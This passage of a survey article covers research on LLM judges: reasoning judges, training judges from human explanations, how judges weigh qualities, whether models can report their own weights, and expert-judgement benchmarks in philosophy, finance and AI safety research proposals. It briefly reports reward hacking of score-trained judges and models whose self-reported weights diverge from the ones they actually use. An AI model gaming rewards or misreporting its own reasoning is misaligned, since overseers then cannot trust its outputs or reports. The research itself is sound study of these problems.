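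Two of their cases show why. In the first, the judge compared two answers to the question of how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. Without reasoning, it preferred the more detailed answer, which was wrong. With reasoning, it worked out the correct count of 8 by taking the seven multiples of 7 and adding one because 49 contains 7 twice. The second case was a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration. The judge chose the better answer without reasoning, but with reasoning it marked that answer down for side issues, such as not fully explaining why one tuning fork was preferable to another, and chose the worse one.

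Judge models are poor at telling when they need to reason. When Zhang and colleagues asked them whether a question required reasoning, they answered yes more than 99% of the time. A small separate network, trained on past successes and failures, chose better. With this network, one pair of Llama-based judges reached 80.4% accuracy using 2.5 times as much compute as direct verdicts, while reasoning about every question gave 79.9% accuracy and used 4.1 times as much.

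That pair also offers some evidence about training. The reasoning judge was a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on traces from R1, with no training specifically for judging. It scored 79.9%, compared with 67.3% for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning skills learned from solving problems transfer to judging. This is plausible for verdicts that depend on solving a problem, but the test questions include much mathematics and code, and the two models differ in more than whether they were trained on traces.

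More reasoning can make some verdicts worse, even in recent models. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tests judges that assess, step by step, how well an AI agent is operating a computer. Most of their verdicts improved with more reasoning effort, but two of the models generally got worse at judging whether a subgoal was feasible, apparently because longer reasoning made them too optimistic. This is one of the test's more subjective questions, because it can be unclear whether a task is impossible or nobody has found a way to do it yet.

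### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

If irrelevant considerations are part of the problem, training could reward a judge for finding the relevant ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, began by measuring how often judges find them. In one case, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 preferred the second set of advertisements because the first was too long and left out the product's name, which a human expert had also noted. The smaller o3-mini preferred the same set for its emoji and its label, "Under 100 Characters". Of the expert's four reasons, o3 found three and o3-mini found none.

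Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 judges with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct verdicts, and the reasons they gave got worse. The share of human reasons that a judge found fell from 25% to 21%. The share of its own reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%.

They then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons, so a wrong verdict gets no reward even if the reasons are good. The score is higher when more of the judge's reasons match the expert's and when the matches come early in the judge's list. If the expert gave four reasons and the judge's first and third match two of them, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42.

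With this reward, the judge found 37% of the human reasons, and average accuracy on two benchmarks rose from 80.3% to 84.6% for the larger of two judges. On creative writing, with reasons from a different group of people, the judge found 25% of the human reasons, compared with 24% before training and 17% after training on verdicts alone. On this unfamiliar material, the method barely improved the judge but avoided the decline seen after training on verdicts alone.

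Wang and colleagues also used the larger judge to train another model, which scored 69.1% on creative writing in Arena-Hard-V2, compared with 62.0% when the verdict-only judge supplied the reward. This is weak evidence of better writing, because a Llama model scored 89.6% on the same benchmark without doing the tasks. Rewarding the judge only for its reasons failed, because its verdicts then contradicted its reasoning.

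*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) uses no human reasons and instead trains a judge to write whatever trace best predicts the score. It reports better results than several other kinds of reward model, but a trace chosen to predict a score might not include the reasons a person would give.

### Feedback that names the decisive criterion

People who compare answers for a living often write a sentence or two about why they preferred one. In September 2026 Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, used these explanations to teach a judge which criterion had decided each case. The method works in three steps:

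1. The model reads a request and two answers, and writes its own assessment.
2. A slowly updated copy of the model reads the same assessment with the human explanation added to its prompt. At each position, it gives its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's.

The copy acts as the teacher, and its only advantage over the student is that it has the explanation. The training loss is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over all positions. KL divergence measures how much the two sets differ and is zero when they match. The student writes its own trace instead of copying a finished one and gets a correction at each word, whereas outcome-rewarded RL gives a single reward for the whole assessment.

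The corrections fall disproportionately on the words that name a criterion, as they should. These words made up 0.4% of the tokens in a sample of assessments but 11% of the loss. In one assessment of a story, the student put 83% of its probability on "Originality" as the next criterion. The teacher, whose prompt included a human explanation that stressed factually verifiable details, spread its probability over alternatives such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity". In other places, the explanation made the teacher almost certain of a single word.

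Hong and colleagues suspected that the second kind of correction teaches a judge to memorise particular words. They measured, at each position, how much the explanation reduced the teacher's uncertainty, and left out the 70% of positions with the largest reductions. The table compares judges based on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, on two benchmarks that played no part in training:

| Category | RL on verdicts | Explanations, all positions | Explanations, selected positions |
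|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 74.1 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| Factuality | 71.8 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 80.0 | 86.3 | 85.7 |
| Precise instructions | 42.5 | 40.6 | 48.8 |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.4 | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 87.4 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
| Average of both benchmarks | 80.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |

The explanations helped by 2 to 9 points across the two model sizes tested in the first three categories, which Hong and colleagues count as subjective. RL did better on these mathematical questions, where the criterion is obvious but hard to apply. The division is imperfect, since factual errors are often checkable, and safety, which usually involves weighing one thing against another, favoured RL. At this size, the explanations brought no overall gain when all positions were kept or when a random 70% were left out, so the choice of positions mattered.

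The RL judge never saw the explanations and wasn't corrected at every word, so the comparison can't show how much each difference mattered. The study didn't include a teacher that knew only the correct verdict, which would have separated the two effects. A comparison with rubrics suggests that the content of the explanations matters. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a rubric for each training example, nearly eight times as long as the human explanation. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained with these rubrics averaged 77.7%, compared with 79.0% for one trained with the human explanations. Hong and colleagues suggest that the rubrics added criteria that had not decided the case, which would be the same fault that caused the reasoning judge's mistake on the tuning forks.

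The researchers also had each judge choose the best of eight pieces of creative writing by the same model. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the chosen pieces with reference answers. The RL judge's picks won 55.6% of the time, and those of the judge trained on selected positions won 63.2%. Choosing among eight ordinary answers puts far less pressure on a judge than a thousand steps of RL, so the second judge could still be easy to hack. The scores also don't show whether the explanations taught it to notice more qualities or to weigh the same ones differently.

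## When judges see the same qualities but weigh them differently

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 LLM judges two answers to a user who asked for the best home workout routine. Answer A explains that it depends on the person's fitness and training history, and recommends seeing a doctor or trainer. Answer B lists six exercises. Eight judges preferred A and eleven preferred B. Yet all 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent reply on insight found A more insightful.

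Cao and colleagues therefore split a verdict into two parts. Perception is how the judge compares the answers on a single quality, such as specificity, and prioritisation is how much each quality counts towards its overall choice. To measure these separately, they gave 21 LLM judges, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Each judge chose the better answer overall and, in separate prompts, the answer with more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, humour and factual accuracy. Every attribute prompt ran twice, with the answers in opposite orders, for a total of 182.7 million prompts. A result counted only if the judge picked the same answer both times.

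### The weighting model

For each judge, Cao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts its overall choices from its attribute readings:

P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here d is +1 if A has more of the attribute, −1 if B has more, and 0 if the judge gave no consistent reading. Each w is a criterion weight, and the intercept b is any general lean towards A or B. The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the total into a probability.

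Suppose the intercept is zero and only two attributes matter. A is more insightful (+1) and B is more specific (−1). With invented weights for two judges, the formula gives:

| | Weight on insight | Weight on specificity | Total | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Judge 2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 − 1.1 = −0.6 | 0.35 |

Judge 1 leans towards A and Judge 2 towards B, although both could write the same two observations in their reasoning traces.

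With weights fitted to real judges, the formula predicted about 82% of their choices. The weights describe only the judges' behaviour, because a model could reach its verdicts quite differently and still make choices that a weighted sum predicts well.

### How far the judges agreed on qualities

When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. Random guessing would give 50%. Cao and colleagues call this agreement "hidden consensus". The figures exclude the two smallest judges, which picked whichever answer appeared second about 80% of the time.

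The 85.9% covers only comparisons on which both judges gave consistent readings, about 22% of all comparisons for pairs where the judges picked different winners. With a single reading per attribute, agreement falls to 69.5%. On single readings, judges also agreed no more often about attributes in general (76.5%) than about the overall winner (76.7%). So the judges agree where the difference between two answers is clear enough for both to report it reliably.

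Agreement also varies by attribute. Judges who chose different winners agreed 96% of the time on which answer was more verbose, but only 60% of the time on which was more internally consistent. Across all 21 judges, agreement was 66.0% on final-answer correctness and 64.2% on factual accuracy. It averaged 76.8% for the quarter of attributes with the largest fitted weights and 87.1% for the quarter with the smallest, though some heavily weighted attributes were exceptions, such as harmfulness at 91.5%. A judge can easily tell which answer is longer, but it may have to solve the problem to tell which is correct, so much of the disagreement about correctness is probably error rather than a difference in standards.

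A study with seven people found the same pattern. On 21 pairs that had divided the LLM judges, people agreed 57.6% of the time about the winner and 92.8% about attributes. One pair compared two styles of stand mixer. All seven people found one answer more concise and the other more vivid, but they split three to three on the winner, with one abstaining. Cao and colleagues picked both the cases and the two or three attributes for each, so the study can't show how common the pattern is among people.

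### Stable weights that differ between judges

If judges largely see the same qualities, they could still disagree because they weigh them differently. Cao and colleagues looked at cases in which two judges both gave consistent readings on at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one attribute. Some of the 14.5% may come from attributes that one of the judges didn't read consistently. The disagreement rate fell to 7.5% when the researchers required 40 shared readings instead of 20, but the higher threshold also selects pairs with clearer differences, which may be easier to judge.

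The fitted weights are more direct evidence. Cao and colleagues fitted each judge's weights twice, on separate halves of the data, and the two sets matched closely, with a corrected reliability of 0.911 to 0.986. Between different judges, the average correlation was only 0.609. Simulated judges with identical weights would have averaged 0.944, so noise doesn't explain the low correlation. Differences in how the judges perceived the qualities don't explain it either, because the correlation was still only 0.575 when every judge's weights were fitted to the same majority readings. On those shared readings, Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness, while Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions above correctness.

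Replacing a judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B lowered prediction accuracy from 82.2% to 79.9%, while replacing its attribute readings lowered it to 73.9%. The two replacements change the judge by different amounts, so these results can't settle whether weights or perception matters more, but perception clearly remains an unsolved problem.

The weight given to each quality also differs between preference datasets. Choosing the more verbose answer matches 79% of the labels in Nectar, a dataset of AI preferences, but only 27% in the PPE Best-of-K benchmark. Part of this reversal comes from how each dataset's builders paired the answers. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports a smaller difference in human feedback, where two datasets favoured politeness and a third, from the public voting site Arena, hardly did. Preferences on most other traits were similarly strong in all three.

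People's overall scores can also hide weights that few would defend. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) used a similar regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered an answer's score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A model trained on such scores would learn those weights, whether or not the developer wanted them.

### Changing the weights without retraining the judge

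Cao and colleagues used the formula to adapt judges to new standards. They kept each judge's attribute readings and fitted new weights to the labels of a target dataset, a method they call reweighting. Average agreement with the labels on held-out examples rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

More than a quarter of that gain comes from one dataset, RM-Bench. In every pair taken from it, the preferred answer was plain and the rejected one was elaborate, so weights that penalised length and formatting were nearly enough to predict the label. Without RM-Bench, the average gain is 3.99 points. On JudgeBench, where correctness matters a great deal, reweighting lowered average agreement by 2.35 points. Kimi-K3, the most accurate judge before adaptation, fell from 93.5% to 80.5% there, apparently because its direct verdicts had depended on information that the attribute readings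 didn't capture.

The researchers compared reweighting with two alternatives on four judges. One was SFT on the winners alone, a form of label-only training. The other was a rubric, added to the prompt, that listed the six attributes with the largest weights for that dataset. The table gives agreement with the labels in per cent:

| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
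|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.79 | 66.74 | 70.79 | 66.91 |
| SFT, 256 labels per dataset | 65.70 | 66.43 | 70.96 | 64.81 |
| Reweighting, 256 labels per dataset | 67.78 | 70.80 | 72.46 | 70.16 |
| SFT, all labels | 72.94 | 73.50 | 75.65 | 68.48 |
| Reweighting, all labels | 69.49 | 71.58 | 74.29 | 72.04 |
| Rubric of six attributes | 66.83 | 68.14 | 73.33 | 68.07 |
| Reweighting, same six attributes | 68.58 | 70.94 | 73.26 | 70.69 |

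With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting beat SFT on all four judges, and SFT made two of them worse. With all the labels, about 2,100 for a typical dataset, SFT did better on three of the four. Cao and colleagues suggest that a bare verdict doesn't show whether a model should change what it perceives or how much weight it gives each quality. Reweighting avoids this problem because it learns only the weights. Given enough verdicts, SFT can also improve the model's perception or learn trade-offs that fixed weights can't express. The researchers ran each SFT condition only once, so small differences may not be reliable.

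Reweighting needs few labels. In a separate experiment with nine judges and three datasets, its gains flattened after 128 to 256 labels. But judging a new pair with the full formula takes 174 prompts, two for each attribute, while a fine-tuned judge needs only one.

Rubrics improved all four judges, but reweighting the same six attributes improved three of them more and the fourth almost exactly as much. A rubric lists the criteria but doesn't set their weights. Cao and colleagues also report that the rubric moved Qwen3.5-4B's weights further from the target while its accuracy rose. Distance from the target is hard to interpret, because reweighting on six attributes also ended further from the full set of target weights than the unadapted judge, yet was more accurate than using the rubric.

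### An inference about traces

None of the models in these adaptation experiments learned from traces, so any conclusion about traces is an inference. If judges can write the same observations and reach opposite verdicts, those observations can teach a model what to look for but not how to decide. How a judge weighs the observations affects only the step from them to the verdict, which may take up a few words at the end of a long trace. If so, a model may be able to reuse a list of considerations across tasks but must learn how to weigh them again for each standard.

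The hiring model, for instance, could keep its list for a new employer and set the weights from a few hundred of that employer's past decisions. Some traces contain information about weights. The feedback used by Hong and colleagues, for example, names the decisive criterion, but it reflects the weights of whoever wrote it.

A method for personalising reward models divides the problem in the same way. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, treat each person's preferences as a weighted sum of features that everyone shares:

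reward for person h = w_h · φ(request, answer)

The model learns the features φ from many people's choices. For a new person, it keeps φ fixed and learns only that person's weights w_h from a few examples. The paper's mathematical analysis also suggests collecting choices from many people. If the number of people is fixed, more examples from each can't remove all of the error, and if the number of examples is fixed, the bound on the error is lowest when each example comes from a different person. By analogy, hiring decisions from fifty employers should teach a more reusable list of considerations than the same number of decisions from one employer. However, the features φ are learned numbers rather than written considerations, so the method supports separating shared considerations from personal weights but doesn't show that reasoning traces could teach those considerations.

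Cao and colleagues propose a more direct test of the inference. The experiment would train copies of one model on the same pairs of answers, but with different target trade-offs. It would also compare training on winners alone with training that also states the trade-off. Measuring attribute readings before and after training would show whether the model had changed what it detected or only how it chose.

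### Can a model state its own weights?

Stating the weights in the trace would help only if the statement were accurate. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report weights they have learned. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary agents. One agent, Macbeth, chose between flats according to random weights on five attributes, such as ceiling height. The training data did not include any agent's weights.

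After training, the models' choices followed the intended weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. When the models were asked how heavily they weighed each attribute, their answers had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights they used. The original models' guesses had almost no correlation with those weights, so the trained models weren't relying on common sense. Training on correct reports for half of the agents raised the correlations between reported and actual weights for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

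Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that a model can learn to weigh qualities in its choices well before it can report the weights it uses. Early in training, the correlation between Qwen3-32B's choices and the intended weights was 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. These later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had still been trained only on choices. Smaller Qwen3 models learned the choices about as well but didn't learn to report their weights accurately under the same training.

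Models can therefore learn weights from verdicts alone, whereas traces often omit them. The results also give a reason to distrust the weights that do appear in traces. A teacher model might write that references matter most while its choices depend mainly on experience, and a student trained on both the traces and the choices would get contradictory information.

### Weights that change with the case

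A fixed set of weights for each standard may be too simple, because the importance of a quality often depends on the request. One user in Cao and colleagues' collection asked, "Whats 1 + 1.. 11 right?" One answer played along with the joke, and the other corrected the sum. The people in the study agreed that the first was funnier and the second more rigorous, but four preferred the joke, one preferred the correction and two didn't choose. Humour should count for a lot if the user is joking, and for very little in an answer about care after a tooth extraction. Cao and colleagues accept that fixed weights are a limitation, and suggest this as one reason why SFT on all the labels beat reweighting on three judges.

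Describing the qualities differently can remove some of this dependence from the weights. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) fitted a weighted sum to the scores that Google's Gemini 2.0 gave freelancers for particular jobs, and the sum explained 90% of the variation. When a job required people on site, a freelancer's preference for remote work lowered the score by half a point, about as much as a mismatch in skills did. The same preference would presumably matter much less for a remote job. But if the list of qualities contains "the candidate's preference conflicts with the job" instead of "the candidate prefers remote work", that item can have the same weight for both jobs. The model then has to recognize the conflict, and training on reasoning traces could teach it to check for one.

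Other cases need new weights. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) work them out for each request without labelled verdicts. Their method starts with a list of criteria for the request and has an LLM compare them two at a time, in both orders. If the LLM consistently finds one criterion more important, that criterion should get α times the weight of the other, where α is a fixed number. If the comparisons contradict each other too much, the LLM repeats them with access to its earlier reasons.

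The method puts the resulting ratios in a table M and finds weights w that satisfy Mw = λw, where λ is the table's largest eigenvalue. If the comparisons are fully consistent, the weights reproduce every ratio exactly. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for the capital of France. One answer correctly says Paris, and the other is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights on correctness, heading and closing, the wrong answer wins by 2/3 to 1/3. If α is 4, and correctness beats the other two criteria while those two tie, the weights are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and the correct answer wins by 2/3 to 1/3.

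Equal weights picked the preferred answer 73.0% of the time on average across six benchmarks. Asking an LLM for all the weights at once gave 73.2%, and the pairwise method gave 75.7%. Much of that improvement doesn't require knowing what matters most for the request, since a rival method that only reduces the weight of overlapping criteria reached 74.7%. Yang and colleagues chose α and the threshold for repeating comparisons separately for each benchmark, which may have inflated their result.

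The experiment weakens the claim that a model must learn all its weights from examples. An LLM can work out from the request alone that naming the right capital matters more than a friendly closing. It is less likely to work out whether a particular employer would trade five years of experience for a better reference. Yang and colleagues compared their weights with equal weights and other ways of deriving them, but not with weights fitted to verdicts made under a given standard, so they didn't test how much those verdicts would help. They warn that in specialised fields such as healthcare, the LLM may not know enough to tell which criteria matter, and suggest having experts specify the comparisons.

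## Expert judgement learned from verdicts alone

Experts may not need to write their reasoning down if a few hundred verdicts can teach a model how to weigh qualities it already detects. Two studies from 2026, one in philosophy and one in finance, greatly improved models without any expert-written reasoning. A benchmark from the same year suggests that without such training, even the strongest models can predict experts' verdicts poorly.

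### Rating critiques of philosophical arguments

Philosophers often agree on whether an objection is good, even though they rarely settle the question itself. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) relied on this agreement to build LMCA, a dataset of 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Human raters gave each critique an overall score from 0 to 1 and separate scores for qualities such as correctness, clarity and how central the disputed point is to the argument. Emery Cooper scored all but five of the critiques, and other raters scored some of them as well.

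One of the texts is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The critique that the first premise already contains an "ought" fails because that premise only reports what she believes, and three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05. The same raters gave 0.95, 1 and 1 to a better critique, which is that the second premise contains a hidden moral claim, since her beliefs about what people ought to do can't all be true unless people ought to do those things.

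Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9. It first wrote several paragraphs of analysis and noted that the premise describes a belief, but still concluded that the premise contains a hidden moral claim. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without thinking much.

The main measure is a ranking error. A judge gets a penalty only when it reverses the expert's order of two critiques of the same text, and the penalty is the difference between the expert's two scores. The measure averages the penalties over all pairs for a text, then over all texts. If the expert's scores for three critiques are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model swaps only the last two, the error for that text is 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13. Random scores gave an error of 0.173 on the dataset, and the best model in 2025, GPT-5, got 0.080.

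Cooper and colleagues also compared ten pairs of similar models, one with a "thinking" mode and one without. Thinking lowered the error in six pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one, and most changes were small. Their best guess is that models learn this kind of thinking mainly from mathematics and code, and that it doesn't generalise to conceptual questions. However, the models without thinking also wrote an analysis before giving a score, so the test can't show whether written reasoning is better than none.

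### A single digit instead of an analysis

The 2026 post *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training Qwen 3.6-27B on these scores with no written reasoning. The model reads a text and a critique and replies with one digit from 0 to 9. Its rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability it gives each one.

Training the model only to get this average right would have a flaw. Suppose the expert's score corresponds to a 7. A model that puts 78% on 9 and 22% on 0 has an average of 7, although it gives the digit 7 no probability at all. The researchers therefore set a target probability for every digit, following a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the expert's score. With an invented width of one digit, the targets for a score of 7 would be:

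| Digit | 0 to 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target probability | 0.5% | 5.4% | 24.3% | 40.1% | 24.3% | 5.4% |

The training loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ q log p, where q is the target probability for a digit, p is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over all ten digits. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. The model that split its probability between 9 and 0 would have a very high loss, because it gives almost no probability to the digits that hold most of the target probability. A model that favoured 8 would have a much lower loss, which is reasonable, since the expert might well have given an 8 on another day.

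Before any training, written reasoning made little difference to Qwen's ranking error, which was 0.1082 when it answered with a digit and 0.0997 when it reasoned first. Opus 4.8 gained more from reasoning, with its error falling from 0.0651 to 0.0501. (Its probabilities aren't available, so the researchers averaged eight quick answers instead.) The result for Opus 4.8 suggests that a stronger model can benefit from reasoning on this task.

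The researchers divided the data into training and test sets in five different ways and trained a copy on each for three passes. The error on new critiques fell every time, and training closed about half of the gap between the original model and Opus 4.8 with reasoning. For one of the five divisions, they also trained a copy for twelve passes:

| Ranking error on new critiques | In English | In Mandarin translation |
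|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| After 3 passes | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| After 12 passes | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

The copy trained for twelve passes was trained on 262 critiques, fewer than the 343 used for three passes. By the end it reproduced its training scores almost exactly, which can be a sign of memorisation, but its error on new critiques had halved. A few hundred scores can hardly teach a model philosophy, so it is more likely, as the researchers also suggest, that the model could already judge these arguments better than its original ratings showed and that the scores taught it to use that ability.

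### What the scores taught

Most of the gain was on bad critiques, especially those written by models. One test set had 58 model-written critiques that the expert had scored at 0.1 or lower. The untrained model gave them 0.72 on average and rated 29% of them at 0.9 or higher. It rated only 10% of 42 equally bad critiques written by people that highly. After training, it rated none of the critiques in either group at 0.9 or higher.

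The untrained model may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for good argument. The dataset may also have contributed, because Cooper and colleagues deliberately added model-written critiques that the best LLM judges disagreed about or wrongly rated highly. The test therefore contains many cases that judges tend to get wrong, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

The researchers tested the model on rewritten critiques to check whether it had only memorised wording, and the gains remained. The Mandarin results were less consistent. After three training passes, the model did worse than the untrained one in two of the five divisions, but the copy trained for twelve passes did nearly as well in Mandarin as in English.

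These tests rule out memorised wording but not every shortcut. A model could still judge by length, because a long critique usually stays long when someone rewrites or translates it, and Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong. Long, carefully written critiques that miss the point would make a harder test. The results also come from new examples of a trained task, scored to the same standard, so they don't show transfer to another kind of judgement.

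The researchers avoided traces for practical reasons. LMCA has few written comments, and an expert needs much more time to write good reasoning than to score a critique. Having a model reason several times about each critique also takes more compute, and the ratings vary from one attempt to the next.

They hope to use such judges as a source of rewards, and they expect reward hacking to be a major problem. A low error on a fixed set of critiques is little reassurance, because the judges that Liu and colleagues trained only on scores also did well on a fixed test but failed when used to provide rewards. The judges trained on traces held up better.

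### Deciding what an investor should read

In June 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* made a more ambitious case for learning from verdicts. Its authors work at the hedge fund Bridgewater, whose investors sort through many articles, reports and emails every day. Three of the six tasks are about relevance, such as whether an article matters to a senior investor or whether a central bank document signals a change in interest rates. The other three involve separating boilerplate from new material.

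For example, a report that US stocks had fallen sharply after Donald Trump threatened new tariffs on China counted as relevant, but a report that Trump insisted Greenland was his did not, even though it also combined geopolitics and finance.

Versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini averaged about 50% accuracy with a prompt that only stated the task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote instructions and redefined some of the tasks. They explained, for example, that news of a small company's stock market debut is financially relevant but uninteresting to an investor who follows whole economies. The models did better when they could label an article "relevant but uninteresting". These changes raised average accuracy to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2%. Automatic methods of improving the prompt did not raise accuracy further.

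After training, the open model Qwen3-235B scored 84.7%. It made 29.8% fewer mistakes than the best of the other models and cost about a fourteenth as much to run.

None of the training data included reasoning written by experts. The labels came first from outside vendors, and many were wrong. To find the errors cheaply, the researchers trained a model on the labels, tested it on the same examples, and asked experts to review only the cases where the model still disagreed with the label. RL on the corrected labels then used this reward for each attempt:

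r = reward − β × average(log p_student − log p_teacher)

The second term lowers the reward when the model assigns much higher probabilities to its own words than the teacher does, and β sets the size of the penalty. The teacher was an earlier version of the same model. Every 20 steps, the current version replaced the teacher if it had achieved the best validation score so far. This kept the training stable without adding outside knowledge.

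The experts contributed only verdicts, but RL also reinforces any reasoning in a successful attempt, so this differed from ordinary label-only training. The researchers mention reading an early model's reasoning traces but don't state whether the final model reasons before it answers. The result therefore shows that a model can learn these tasks without examples of expert reasoning, but it doesn't establish whether a model can learn them without writing out its own reasoning.

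Labels and ordinary RL weren't enough to beat the best of the other models:

| Model or training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 44.8% |
| Basic RL | 73.5% |
| Full method | 84.7% |
| Without alternating between tasks, one batch at a time | 72.2% |
| Without the modified RL loss | 74.6% |
| Without a teacher | 72.4% |
| With the untrained model as a fixed teacher | 81.6% |
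| Best frontier model, with expert instructions | 78.2% |

Removing the alternation, the modified loss or the teacher lowered accuracy by at least 10 points, more than the trained model's lead over the best frontier model. So a comparison between traces and labels could easily give a misleading result if one copy happened to suit the training method better.

PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street's Own Data Just Beat GPT* notes that Thinking Machines and Bridgewater both have a commercial interest in the results. The researchers trained the model on Tinker, a Thinking Machines product that the study recommends. Bridgewater's own version of the study, *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, credits the fund's proprietary "investor-taste labels", so the result also advertises the value of its private data.

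PYMNTS also attributes the frontier models' failures to Bridgewater's private ways of working, which those models had no access to. This seems right for at least some of the tasks. For instance, exactly where boilerplate begins in an email is partly a matter of convention, which a model can learn from labels alone.

### Choosing between research proposals

Research proposals are a harder test, because experts often disagree about them. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the task was to predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

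The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident after the discussion. Baig and colleagues estimated human accuracy from the scores of researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion. Those scores matched the benchmark's labels 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

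The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. Nearly all the others scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing, including two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, that did very well on general tests. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

Reasoning may have helped the best model, Fable 5. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. But no other model improved in both formats, and 12 points is only about eleven pairs.

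One clear fault was that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although their instructions included the researchers' rubric, under which raters should not focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points, so the written instruction had apparently not been enough to correct the weighting.

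Seeing some of the researchers' past preferences helped certain models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Opus 5. In their written justifications, models often relied on crude rules, such as favouring the techniques a particular researcher tended to like. Models can therefore learn a shortcut from verdicts given without reasons. But Baig and colleagues put these examples only in the prompt, and training on them might have a different effect.

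The human figure of 77% depends partly on which judgements were counted. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time about proposals for the same question, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues report that agreement rose to 68% after discussion when they counted only strongly confident judgements, and rose further when they also required a two-point gap. Much of the increase came from the filtering. Across all levels of confidence, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after it, while among strongly confident judgements it rose from 59% to 68%.

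In the LessWrong comments on *TASTE*, one reader objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements while the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their judgements. Another reader estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion.

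### Do experts know more than they can write down?

The Bridgewater researchers argue that much of an expert's judgement can't be put into words. Their investors find the six tasks trivial but struggle to explain how they decide. A prompt can contain only what an expert can express, whereas training on verdicts lets a model work out the rest. If this is right, an expert's trace would leave out some of what mattered or replace it with a plausible story, which a model trained on the trace might learn.

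The results suggest that experts can explain a good deal of how they judge. Written instructions raised the frontier models' accuracy by about 25 points, and the trained model scored only 6.5 points above the best of them. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because they involve different models. Some of the remaining gap may reflect knowledge that investors can't express, but some may reflect conventions that nobody had thought to write down.

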